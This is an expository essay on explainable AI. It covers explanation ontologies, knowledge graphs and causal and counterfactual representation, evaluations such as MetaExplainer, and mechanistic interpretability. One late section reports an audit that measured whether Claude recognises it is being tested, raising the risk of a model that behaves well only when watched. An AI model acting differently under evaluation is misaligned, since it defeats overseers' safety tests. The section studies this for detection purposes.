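The 2020 ontology drew on a study of clinicians reported in *Designing for AI Explainability in Clinical Context* (Gruen, Chari and colleagues, 2021), a paper presented at a workshop on trustworthy AI for healthcare. The researchers first asked three diabetes specialists what support they needed when applying treatment guidelines. They then built a prototype and walked clinicians through it with a complex patient, noting how the clinicians reasoned and which explanations they needed. Clinicians needed everyday and contextual explanations more than half the time. The researchers also found uses for other types, such as scientific explanations to cite studies supporting a drug, and counterfactual explanations to show how new information about the patient would change the recommendation.

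This is useful evidence that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which only describe how a model responds to its inputs, don't supply everything doctors want. But the main result depends on the researchers' decision to count "clinical pearls", small pieces of advice from doctors' experience, as everyday explanations. Classifying them as expert knowledge would have shown less need for everyday explanations. The 2023 version's definition of everyday explanations now explicitly includes expert knowledge, which makes the count more consistent but the word "everyday" less apt. The study also recorded which explanations clinicians needed but didn't measure whether receiving them led to better treatment.

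Chari's group evaluated the ontology itself with *competency questions*, which are questions that an ontology should be able to answer. The 2020 paper has five. For instance, a designer can ask which AI models can generate trace-based explanations, and the answer is knowledge-based systems and decision trees. A designer can also ask which explanations suit a system that has ranked several medications, and the answer is contrastive ones. The 2023 paper adds questions about the use cases, such as why someone should eat the cauliflower soup. Chari's group also showed the questions to two system designers from their own lab, who suggested clearer wording and wanted to see more of what the ontology could do in particular domains.

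These tests show that the ontology covers the information its builders thought designers would need, and that designers can retrieve it. Chari's group argue that looking up the same requirements in ordinary documentation would be cumbersome. That is plausible, and one could test it by giving some designers the ontology and others a well-organised document.

The tests can't show that the explanations are true. When a designer asks which factors contribute most to credit approval, the query returns the factors that someone entered as facts, and it would do so even if those factors had no effect on approval. The tests also don't show that anyone understands the explanations, since no applicant or patient had to use one to predict an output or make a decision. In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) later had 20 students and researchers rate explanations from a system built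 on the ontology, but did not test whether the raters understood them.

### Rival kinds or independent dimensions

A designer need not pick just one of the fifteen types, because an explanation can belong to several. "Contrastive" describes the form of a question, for example, while "scientific" describes where the knowledge comes from. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused you rather than approving you because your score is below 10, and a study of past loans found that 30% of people with such scores default." This explanation is contrastive, scientific and statistical.

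Most of the types fit into a few independent dimensions:

| Dimension | Types |
|---|---|
| Form of the question | Contrastive, counterfactual |
| Source of the knowledge | Everyday, scientific, contextual |
| Kind of evidence | Case-based, statistical, simulation-based |
| What the explanation describes | Trace-based, data, responsibility |
| The concern it addresses | Fairness, impact, safety and performance |

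Rationale explanations are hard to place because nearly any explanation of a decision gives reasons for it.

The drug example shows the overlap under the ontology's own definitions. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) includes it as a sixth use case and lists "contrastive" as the only inferred type. But the explanation draws on a recommendation that used scientific knowledge from the guidelines. If the designer also recorded the study behind the guidelines, the explanation would meet the second condition for a scientific explanation, and the reasoner could classify it as both contrastive and scientific.

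OWL allows an individual to belong to several classes, so the overlap is not a logical error. Chari and colleagues noted that the explanations people receive combine several types, and they called for "hybrid" explanations. A simulation-based explanation, they wrote, can have statistical and trace-based elements. The overlap causes problems when designers use the list to choose a single type, as in the competency question about which type "best suits" a user's question. A doctor who asks "Why Drug B over Drug A?" may need both the contrast and the study.

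Some questions in the ontology also fall under more than one type of explanation. "How has the data been used to train the ML model?" appears under data explanations and under safety and performance explanations. The ontology file has an additional class, evidence-based explanations, for the question of what studies support a recommendation. This is nearly the same as the question for scientific explanations.

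Describing each explanation by its position on every dimension would be better. A designer could then ask for an explanation that is contrastive, draws on statistics and concerns one applicant. The ontology already does something similar for explanation methods. For example, it applies the labels static, local and post-hoc to methods that explain a prediction by showing similar training cases. Earlier classifications also differ in what they sort by. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, lists one that focuses on types of users and another based on the knowledge an explanation contains.

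"Everyday" would need different treatment even then, because it depends on the listener. A remark about blood sugar may be common knowledge to a diabetes specialist and new to the patient. An ontology could represent "everyday" as a relation between an explanation and a person rather than a kind of explanation.

### Other explanation ontologies

The Explanation Ontology had reached version 3.0.0 by the time of Chari and colleagues' 2025 paper. It still uses classes from Tiddi and colleagues' pattern. Since version 2.0, it has also been able to represent the contextual and contrastive explanations that once required a separate Food Explanation Ontology.

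The ontology in *iSee* (2024) is instead meant to help designers reuse explanation strategies that worked for others. A designer describes a system and its users' needs, and the platform retrieves the most suitable strategy from similar past cases and adapts it. Once the strategy meets the users' needs, the designer can save it as a new case. Experience with users therefore affects later recommendations, which a fixed list of explanation types doesn't allow. But the platform is designed for user satisfaction, so it could also spread explanations that people like but misunderstand.

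Other projects are narrower but derive more of the explanation automatically. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) describes XAIN, a healthcare framework that uses symbolic reasoning to generate trace-based, contrastive and counterfactual explanations. The paper itself uses explanations to find faults in a system's rules, much as MYCIN's developers first did.

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology for comparing a robot's possible plans. Logical rules determine how two plans compare, and an algorithm turns the result into text. This is an advantage over the credit use case, where a person had to label the facts and foils. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses an algorithm of this kind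 called ACXON, which offers three levels of detail. Its texts contain only facts from the knowledge base and simple connecting words such as "and" or "while". Someone still has to decide which comparison the user wants, and *n* plans allow *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten plans.

These robot explanations can be accurate because the plans are already in a form the ontology can represent. Image classifiers have no such plans, so *OCCAM* intervenes on concepts in images, records how the classifier responds, and organises the results in an ontology that a language model can query. In a test on five classes of images, human and AI judges gave higher scores to explanations that used the ontology than to those that used the same evidence without it. These scores can't show that the explanations match the classifier's internal steps, but the evidence used in the explanations comes from experiments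 on the classifier rather than from information a designer chose to enter.

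## Whether a knowledge graph can represent an explanation

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as *triples*, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, located in, Europe). Such a graph can hold particular facts about the kinds of thing that an ontology defines. Someone who says that knowledge graphs can explain AI may mean that a graph

- holds background knowledge that people can use in explanations;
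- records the parts of an explanation and where they came from;
- contains paths that are themselves explanations.

These claims are progressively harder to defend.

### Background knowledge

A knowledge graph can hold background knowledge. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children didn't include the reason, but a graph could store it as (tetracycline, settles in, growing bones) and (tetracycline, blackens, teeth). A program could then retrieve both triples when a student asked why the rule exists.

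Such knowledge can also help adapt an explanation to its audience. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, imagine a system that predicts heart attacks. It tells a doctor that a patient's risk is 89%, citing asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping segment in the heart trace. For a lay reader, a program replaces these terms with more general ones from an ontology, so the explanation says that the risk is high and cites high blood pressure. They also describe an algorithm that imitates a black-box model with a decision tree. It prefers tests that use general concepts, and this preference made the trees easier to understand.

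In the heart example, which is only an illustration, the ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of the two findings, but a patient could have both findings with normal blood pressure. The lay version would then be false even if the doctor's was true. Someone also has to match the model's inputs to the ontology's terms, which Confalonieri and Guizzardi say requires human supervision and manual adjustment.

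Background knowledge is also about the world, not the model. The triple (large debts, increase, risk of default) may be true and well supported, but default is not part of the lender's rule.

### The loan refusal in triples

A graph can record much of the loan refusal:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | has income | 30 |
| Application 1 | has debts | 12 |
| Application 1 | has score | 6 |
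| Decision 1 | concerns | Application 1 |
| Decision 1 | has outcome | refusal |
| Decision 1 | used | Rule 1 |
| Rule 1 | has threshold | 10 |
| Explanation 1 | explains | Decision 1 |
| Explanation 1 | has author | the lender |

This is useful because if the lender later finds a fault in Rule 1, it can list every decision that used the rule and every letter that explained one of those decisions.

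Other parts of the explanation don't fit into plain triples. A triple links only two things, but a decision involves an application, a rule, an outcome and usually a date. The table therefore makes the decision a node of its own and links everything else to it. Jaimini and Sheth (2022) object in *CausalKG* that intermediate nodes like this make a graph complex and less intuitive.

The table also doesn't record that the applicant has no guarantor. The designer has to state this explicitly, either by adding (Application 1, guarantor on file, no) or by using a special OWL statement that a link does not hold. The lender's rule is harder to record because it contains an "or". A list of triples asserts all of them, so the designer needs extra vocabulary to say that either a high score or a guarantor is enough. A triple can store the scoring formula as text, but an ordinary reasoner can't calculate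 a score from it.

*A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*, by Dragoni and Donadello, proposes an "explanation graph" for AI systems. In 2022, an anonymous reviewer asked whether the graph could represent disjunction and negation, and objected that a list of inputs is not an explanation unless it also shows how the inputs combine.

Causal direction is a subtler problem. The designer could add the correct link (debts of 12, caused, Decision 1). But "caused" is only a name in the graph, so a reasoner would also accept (score of 6, caused, income of 30), which points the wrong way. If the designer declares that causation never runs both ways between the same two things, the reasoner will report an error when the graph contains both directions. It will still accept a link in the wrong direction if the correct one is missing.

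### Recording a counterfactual

"Had the debts been 10, the lender would have approved the loan" is even harder to represent, because neither half is true of the actual application. Adding (Application 1, has debts, 10) and (Decision 1, has outcome, approval) to the graph would assert two falsehoods, so the graph needs a way to refer to these triples without asserting them.

One way to do this is *RDF-star*, which extends the standard format for triples (RDF) so that a whole triple can be the subject or object of another. The designer can then link the triple about debts to the triple about approval with the relation "would have led to".

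Another way is to use a *named graph*, which is a set of triples with its own name. The designer puts the debts of 10, the unchanged income and the missing guarantor into a graph called Case A, puts the approval into Case B, and adds the triple (Case A, would have led to, Case B). This suits the example better because the claim depends on what stays the same. With an income of 25, debts of 10 would have given a score of only 5. More triples can record who made the claim, when, and about which version of the model. The designer still has to make sure other software doesn't treat Case A as fact, since the RDF standard doesn't specify whether the contents of a named graph count as asserted.

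Recording the claim does not verify it. If the designer types 11 instead of 10, the claim is false, because 30 − 2 × 11 = 8. But the graph has the same structure, and a reasoner will find nothing wrong with it. To check the claim, someone has to run the lender's rule on the altered application.

Some systems calculate answers to what-if questions from a graph. In its survey of earlier work, *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) describes one such method, CFKGR, which adds hypothetical premises and uses logical rules to determine which facts change. Such a method could derive the approval if it had the lender's rule.

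Other systems only delete parts of the graph. *CSQL* (2026) turns documents into databases of causal claims. To find out what a factor contributes, it deletes every causal link leading out of that factor and compares a query's results before and after. *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (2026) likens its edits to interventions in a causal model, though one of them also deletes outgoing links. A real intervention on the applicant's debts would instead cut the links *into* the debts, from whatever normally determines them, and keep the link from the debts to the score. Deleting the outgoing link shows which results depend on the debts according to the graph, but not that debts of 10 would have been low enough.

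### Blue ink in the right slot

The Explanation Ontology's conditions do not exclude irrelevant or false statements either. A contextual explanation, for example, needs only links to a recommendation and to contextual knowledge. If a designer enters "The applicant signed in blue ink" as contextual knowledge about the application, and links a letter to this statement and to the refusal, a reasoner will classify the letter as a contextual explanation. It will do the same if the statement is "The applicant has debts of 50", which is false, because the condition specifies only what kind of thing must fill each slot and how the things must be linked.

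The letter would count as an explanation even if the designer didn't call it one, because Chari and colleagues wrote the condition as a definition. Anything that meets it is a contextual explanation, and every contextual explanation is an explanation. An entry in the lender's postal log would also count if someone linked it to the refusal and to the applicant's address. Similarly, a scientific explanation could rest on a retracted study or on a study of an unrelated subject, such as sleep.

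In the health-survey use case, one explanation described which questionnaires were most representative. The reasoner classified it as contextual because patients take part in questionnaires, which therefore fall under the ontology's definition of "environmental context". Chari and colleagues concede that this result is "less obvious" but think such explanations can identify which parts of the context affected a recommendation. The reasoner, however, had not tested whether the questionnaires affected anything.

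A stricter ontology could require every cited fact to be linked to a test in which changing the fact changed the decision. This would encourage lenders to run such tests, and an auditor could repeat them. But the reasoner would still accept a record of a test that nobody had run.

### Why people search for Daniel Radcliffe

So far a person has chosen the facts and the graph has stored them. Dedalo, the program by Tiddi and colleagues, searches a graph for the explanation itself:

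1. It starts with a group of items that behave alike, such as the times when many people search the web for the actor Daniel Radcliffe.
2. It explores public graph data for chains of relations that lead from many of these items to the same value. Each such chain is a candidate explanation.
3. It scores the candidates by how accurately they pick out the group, and keeps expanding the graph to find better ones.
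4. It looks for a path between each candidate and whatever defined the group, in this case Radcliffe.

The search times coincide with the release of Harry Potter films, but also with the under-20 football World Cup, because more than one tournament took place at the same time as a release. Dedalo can't tell the two apart by correlation alone. But the graph contains (Daniel Radcliffe, portrays, Harry Potter) and has no path from Radcliffe to the tournament, so Dedalo can discard the football as a coincidence.

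The path improves on the correlation, but it doesn't explain why playing Harry Potter should lead to web searches. The reader has to know that Radcliffe is an actor, that Harry Potter is a series of films, and that a new film makes people curious about its actors. In Hempel's terms, the path supplies a condition but no law. Tiddi and colleagues planned another component to state the general principle.

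The principle matters because paths are easy to find. A larger graph might well connect Radcliffe to the tournament through his nationality and the England team. A reader who knows that football doesn't make people look up English actors would dismiss that path, but the path itself doesn't include that knowledge. A path also connects the blue ink to the loan refusal, since the applicant used the ink on the form and the lender used the form to decide.

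### Paths from drugs to diseases

Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, tried to make a program prefer the paths that explain more. They work on drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, where a hypothesis is a triple such as (minoxidil, treats, hair loss). Their program, REx, looks for paths from the drug to the disease. Starting from a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that count in an explanation's favour, they identify five difficulties:

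- *Causal detail.* The path needs intermediate steps between the drug and the disease.
- *Relevance.* "Sunitinib is an anti-cancer drug, anti-cancer drugs treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer" is correct but gives little scientific insight.
- *Completeness.* An effect often has several interacting causes, which a single path can't show.
- *Coherence with other knowledge.* This is hard to check, because many scientific graphs have no ontology behind them.
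- *Simplicity.* Solving the other four problems tends to make an explanation longer.

REx learns by trial and error to walk along the links of the graph. At each step it knows only the drug and its current position. Its reward for a walk is *fidelity* times *relevance*. Fidelity is 1 if the walk reaches the disease and 0 otherwise. Relevance is the average *information content* of the links in the path, and a link's information content is the average for the two entities it connects. For an entity *v*, the basic formula is

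IC(*v*) = −log(deg(*v*) / |*G*|)

where deg(*v*) is the number of triples that contain *v* and |*G*| is the number of triples in the graph. With a million triples and logarithms to base 10, an entity in 10 triples has an information content of 5, and one in 10,000 triples has 2. A path through a rarely mentioned gene therefore earns more than one through "cancer".

Well-studied subjects have more links, regardless of how informative they are. To correct for this, the full version groups similar entities and counts each type of link separately. Walks stop as soon as they reach the disease, which keeps them short. REx then keeps the highest-scoring path of each type, joins these paths into one graph and adds general classes from medical ontologies.

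Nunes and colleagues tested how well REx ranked the correct answers in three medical graphs. They used the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position. A program that always ranked the correct answer second would score 0.5.

| Graph | Best rival | REx | REx without the relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetionet | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| PrimeKG | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
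| OREGANO | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.244 |

REx beat its rivals on all three graphs, and the relevance reward helped on two of them. But these scores measure whether the walks ended at the right place, not whether the paths explain anything. As separate evidence on that question, eight of the path types REx found matched ones that earlier research had identified as key mechanisms. Two life-science graduates also rated ten explanations from REx and ten from a rival called MINERVA. REx's ratings were higher every time, but the test was small and measured only satisfaction.

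Their example is vincristine, a drug for blood cancer. In one path, vincristine treats lymphatic cancer, which is associated with the gene TIA1, which is associated with blood cancer. The explanation also draws on the fact that vincristine and a related drug can both cause hearing loss. These are reasons to suspect that vincristine works against blood cancer, but they don't explain how it works, because "associated with" is not a causal relation and hearing loss plays no part in treating the cancer. The explanation is closer to what Biran and McKeown call a justification.

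Other paths come closer to a mechanism. In one, a patient has a mutation in the MET gene, the gene is related to the activity of certain enzymes, and the drug sunitinib inhibits that activity. A doctor who knows that blocking overactive enzymes can slow a tumour can read this as an explanation, but the doctor supplies that principle, as the reader does in the Radcliffe example.

Rarity is also an imperfect sign of relevance. If hardly anyone signs loan forms in green ink, a path through green ink will score higher than one through a common level of debt. Nunes and colleagues add that the predictive performance of REx and its rivals is modest, so in many cases they can't find an explanation, either because the graph is incomplete or because the scientific evidence doesn't exist yet.

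The path accurately shows how REx got from the drug to the disease, but not why its neural network chose each step. Many other programs predict missing triples from numerical representations of the entities, without following a path. To explain these predictions, researchers look for the stored triples that most influenced them. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, tested several such methods on 50 triples that a model had ranked first. They removed the triples that each method picked out and retrained the model. Even with the most effective method, which removed about four triples per prediction, 72% of the predictions stayed in first place. In most cases, then, the model could make the same prediction without the triples that supposedly explained it. Lonardi and colleagues also point out that these methods ignore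 what the triples mean, and that explaining a model's prediction does not reveal causes in the world.

### Adding causes to the graph

Jaimini and Sheth think graphs handle causation badly because a single link from cause to effect contains too little information. They propose using RDF-star to attach the size of the effect to the link. In their main example, a distracted driver suddenly changes lanes and hits another car. The graph would store the total effect of distraction on collisions, the direct effect, and the indirect effect through lane changes.

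A good reply to the complaint that "caused" is only a name is that a graph can also store how a cause changes its effect. The lender's graph could record that each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 2. With the threshold and the rest of the rule, a program could then work out that debts of 10 thousand would have brought approval. A graph can therefore store everything an interventionist explanation of the refusal requires, as long as a separate program does the calculation.

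The causal knowledge in a knowledge graph has to come from outside the graph. Jaimini and Sheth start with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables influence which, and use it with driving data to estimate the effects. If the diagram omits a cause, the knowledge graph will omit it too. Average effects are also not enough to determine what caused a single event. Jaimini and Sheth want to answer questions such as "Was the collision due to phone usage or the slippery roads?" Both can make collisions more likely in general, but the answer depends on what happened in that collision.

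### What makes a triple true

Giancarlo Guizzardi and Nicola Guarino argue that explaining what a graph's statements commit us to is valuable in itself. As Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe the idea, ontologies, knowledge graphs and decision trees themselves need explaining. *Ontological unpacking* explains them by identifying the *truthmakers* of a model's statements, the things in the world that make them true.

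Suppose the graph contains (neighbour's application, has guarantor, neighbour's aunt). This is true because the aunt promised to repay the loan if the neighbour doesn't. An unpacked graph would represent that promise, including who made it, to whom, and when it took effect. One could then ask whether the promise existed when the lender made its decision. If no guarantor is recorded, unpacking also lets one distinguish whether no promise was made or a clerk just forgot to enter it.

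The method reuses general patterns, such as a pattern for promises, across many subjects. Confalonieri and Guizzardi compare these patterns to the argument patterns in Kitcher's unificationist theory.

Unpacking shows that the aunt's promise is why it is true that the neighbour has a guarantor. To explain the lender's approval, we also need the rule that a guarantor is enough. Unpacking also adds detail, so Confalonieri and Guizzardi recommend combining it with ways of simplifying large models. They report that it has produced clear explanations in complex subjects, but say that testing whether people understand such explanations is an open challenge.

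### MetaExplainer, from question to answer

*MetaExplainer*, which Chari and colleagues published in 2025, uses the Explanation Ontology to produce written answers to users' questions. In their test, it explained a model that predicts diabetes, trained on a dataset of 768 patient records. The system has three stages:

1. *Decompose.* A language model translates the question into a logical form and chooses a type of explanation.
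2. *Delegate.* The software looks up which methods the ontology lists for that type and runs them. For a contrastive explanation, for example, it runs SHAP.
3. *Synthesis.* A language model retrieves the relevant results and writes an answer using the ontology's template for that type.

Chari and colleagues evaluated each stage separately and then asked 20 students and researchers for their opinions:

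| What they evaluated | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logical form of the question | F1 of 59.06% | Overlap with the correct form, penalising both missing and extra parts |
| SHAP's feature importances | Faithfulness of 0.71 | Whether the features with high importance are the ones that most affect the model |
| Extracted rules | Fidelity of 0.31 | How far the rules agree with the model |
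| Final text | Faithfulness of 25% | The share of statements in the text that the retrieved results support |
| Users' trust and curiosity | Over 90% positive | The share who gave a rating of neutral or better |

In the first stage, the language model identified the right type of explanation for only about half of the 53 test questions, and it missed all five contrastive questions. The ontology's list of suitable methods doesn't help if the system looks under the wrong type.

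The 0.71 faithfulness score measures how well SHAP's numbers reflect the diabetes model, while the 25% score measures how well the final text reflects the results it was supposed to summarise, so an answer can misreport correct numbers. Chari and colleagues conclude that the texts are accurate and close to the methods' outputs, which is hard to reconcile with 25%. Some of the unsupported statements may be harmless, though. For example, their sample answer ends by saying that such explanations help people make informed judgements, which no result about diabetes could support.

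The sample answer has worse problems. The question is about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18. The answer says that no record matches him but omits that all the records are of women. It then gives two rules, which assign people with a BMI of at most 32.25 to class 0 (no diabetes) and those above 37.05 to class 1. The first rule puts him in class 0, so the rules can't explain a prediction that he has diabetes.

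The participants' ratings don't reflect these faults. Chari and colleagues counted neutral ratings as positive, and report that over 90% of participants responded positively about whether the system had helped them build trust in the AI and satisfied their curiosity. Even with neutral ratings included, only 33% were confident in the system, and 33% liked using it for decisions. The satisfaction score also included agreement with "I want to know more about what the AI did", which could equally mean that the explanation had left something out.

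Chari and colleagues ran these experiments between April and June 2024, and a current language model would probably make fewer mistakes with the questions and the text. Someone would still have to check the text against the results, and the results against the model being explained. One safeguard for the text is to build sentences only from facts in the knowledge base, as the ACXON algorithm does for robots' plans. *From Explanations to Interventions* addresses the second check with a method for explaining a program that makes predictions from a graph of events over time. The method takes candidate changes to the facts from the program's own run, then reruns the program with those changes to see whether the prediction changes.

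## Mechanistic explanations of neural networks

The methods described so far mostly test claims about a model by changing an input and comparing the outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the network does between input and output.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science define a *mechanism* as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains a phenomenon. When a nerve cell fires, for example, the entities are channels in its membrane, and their activities are opening and closing. The channels lie along the cell, and charge flowing in through one opens the next, so a pulse travels down the cell. A list of the channels would not explain the pulse, because it would leave out how they affect one another.

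Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree with the philosophers Kästner and Crook that mechanistic interpretability ultimately seeks explanations of this kind. Such explanations are useful partly because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour can often work out how to change it. Williams and colleagues also take from Kästner and Crook the view that finding these explanations requires something like the scientific method, in which researchers combine several kinds of experiment and revise their theories as results come in. A tool such as SHAP, which produces one set of numbers per output, could supply at most some of the data.

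### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information:

- The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

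For the lender's model, the computational level is the rule about scores and guarantors, together with the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay. The algorithmic level is the sequence of arithmetic steps, and the implementation level is the computer that carries them out.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that we already know essentially everything about how a neural network is implemented, since it consists of matrix multiplications on known hardware. We lack explanations at the other two levels, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want these to be detailed enough to turn into a working program.

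### The same outputs by different steps

Two programs can compute the same thing in different ways. Leaving guarantors aside, suppose program A subtracts twice the applicant's debts from their income and checks whether the result is at least 10. Program B doubles the debts, adds 10, and checks whether the income is at least the total. For our applicant, A computes 30 − 24 = 6 and compares it with 10, while B computes 24 + 10 = 34 and compares it with the income of 30. Both programs refuse the loan, and they agree about every other applicant too.

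If the lender runs program B but explains its decisions by describing program A, the explanation has perfect *behavioural faithfulness*, because it always predicts the right output. It lacks *explanatory faithfulness*, because its steps are not program B's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. Here the explanation gives an intermediate value of 6 where program B has 34.

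This matters to an engineer but not to the applicant, who would be approved with an income of 34 either way. An engineer who believes the description of program A would expect that adding 5 to the intermediate result would change it from 6 to 11 and get the loan approved. If the program is actually B, adding 5 changes the result from 34 to 39, and the loan is still refused.

A copy of the whole network would satisfy the layer-by-layer definition, because it would match every intermediate value, but it would explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress what the network does in a way that helps people understand it. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than its contents. Requiring the values to match exactly is also too strict. A third program might work in halves, computing 15 − 12 = 3 and comparing it with 5. "It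 subtracts twice the debts from the income" seems a good explanation of that program, even though the numbers differ, so researchers need a rule for translating between an explanation's values and the network's.

Outputs can still give clues about the steps. Suppose both programs have a fault and store any intermediate result above 100 as 100. For an applicant with an income of 120 and debts of 60, A gets a score of 0 and correctly refuses the loan. B should require an income of 130 but stores this as 100, so it wrongly approves the loan. An auditor could tell from one such mistake which program the lender runs. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns of failure, and complain that researchers in the field too often treat studying behaviour as a rival to studying mechanisms.

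### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a neural network valid as a mechanistic explanation if it meets four conditions:

- *Model-level.* It explains the network itself, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. This excludes explanations of the surrounding system, such as "a filter blocked the reply".
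- *Ontic.* It refers to things that really exist in the network. This excludes explanations that rely on useful fictions, as LIME's linear model does, even if they predict the output well.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It follows the causes from input to output without gaps. This excludes explanations that cite only a correlation, a general law or a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood".
- *Falsifiable.* In the usual sense, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, this means that some possible observation would count against it. "The network answered this way because its training inclined it to" fails, since it fits any answer.

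The first condition excludes many explanations that people need, for example that a clerk forgot to enter a guarantor. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a network may do little to explain a system in which several models work together or use other software. They regard the field's focus on models as a historical accident and see room for a separate field that explains systems.

For the third condition, they cite both Salmon and Woodward, whose accounts of causal explanation differ. In a typical network, most units in one layer affect most units in the next. An explanation that traced every process leading to an output, as Salmon proposed, would therefore include nearly the whole network. Researchers need Woodward's interventions to find out which parts made a difference to the output.

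Meeting the conditions doesn't make an explanation correct or useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open what makes one mechanistic explanation better than another, which becomes important when different mechanisms fit the same behaviour.

### When activity inside a network represents something

Most mechanistic explanations of neural networks refer to *features*. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use this word both for a pattern of activity inside a network and for the thing that the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the *vehicle* of the representation and the thing it represents the *content*. Finding out what a network represents is a different task from finding the pattern that represents it.

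Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether a pattern of activity represents a property. The criteria could be applied, for example, to a unit in a lender's network that seems to represent having a guarantor.

1. *Information.* The unit's activity must correlate with whether there is a guarantor on file.
2. *Use.* The network must rely on that information, so removing it should make the network's decisions worse.
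3. *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible for the unit to be wrong. If an engineer copies its value from a guaranteed application into ours, the network should become more likely to treat our applicant as having a guarantor.

A correlation alone meets only the first. The unit might carry information about guarantors that later parts of the network don't use, just as the scan of the loan form included the colour of the ink.

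### Looking for a model's awareness of tests

Anthropic's pre-release audit of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 shows how researchers can move from a hypothesis to an intervention. The hypothesis was that the network sometimes represents a conversation as a test even when its output doesn't mention one. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety test and still misbehave in use.

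*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) measured test awareness in Claude with a tool that turns internal activity into text. A research roundup, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, gives the main figures. The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of them, Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate in control conversations from ordinary use was 4%, so a rate just above 5% on one evaluation is weak evidence of test awareness by itself.

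The interventions are more convincing. The researchers used *steering*, which alters a network's internal activity, to change its awareness of being tested. They also edited the tests to change how realistic they were. In both cases, the measured awareness shifted as they had predicted.

These results help explain why the tool reports awareness on these tests. The reports seem to depend on an internal state that researchers can manipulate, and on how realistic the tests are. The results don't explain why Claude behaved well in a particular test, because they measure awareness rather than behaviour. To explain that, researchers would have to reduce the awareness and see whether Claude behaved differently, which is Harding's criterion of use. Even then, the explanation would identify one important state without tracing the steps before and after it, so it would fall short of the gapless account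 that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

### One network, several descriptions

Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network they train to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Depending on the settings they choose, they may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in its place. Many regard this *feature splitting* as a problem because they assume that a network has one true set of features.

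Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that one level of description is more real than the others. Mechanisms in biology contain smaller mechanisms, and biologists don't treat cells as less real than molecules. Which level of a neural network to describe depends on the goal, such as controlling the model's outputs or detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

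Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network has a single *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that faithful explanations match it. But they too think the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude change to it. They also stress that interpretability tools depend on theoretical assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition.

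The loan case suggests that both sides are partly right. If a program subtracts the debts twice, going from 30 to 18 to 6, then "it subtracts 24" is a correct but coarser description of the same steps. A developer may need the finer description and an auditor the coarser one. A description of program B would be wrong about this program at either level. A mechanism can therefore have several correct descriptions, but a useful description is not necessarily correct.

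### Whether people can understand what networks learn

All this work assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain complexity class. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which people could not understand however they were explained.

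They argue that the field needs at least the weak form of the principle, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it. They do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave the class of complexity undefined. Their paper does contain two considerations in its favour. The first is that a network that succeeds on new cases must have picked up regularities in the world, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. This is a reason to expect a short description, but not one in terms people can understand.

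The second is an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people, with enough time, notes and good tools, can likewise understand any intelligence of comparable complexity. But people can carry out every step of a long calculation without understanding why it works, so the analogy needs further argument.

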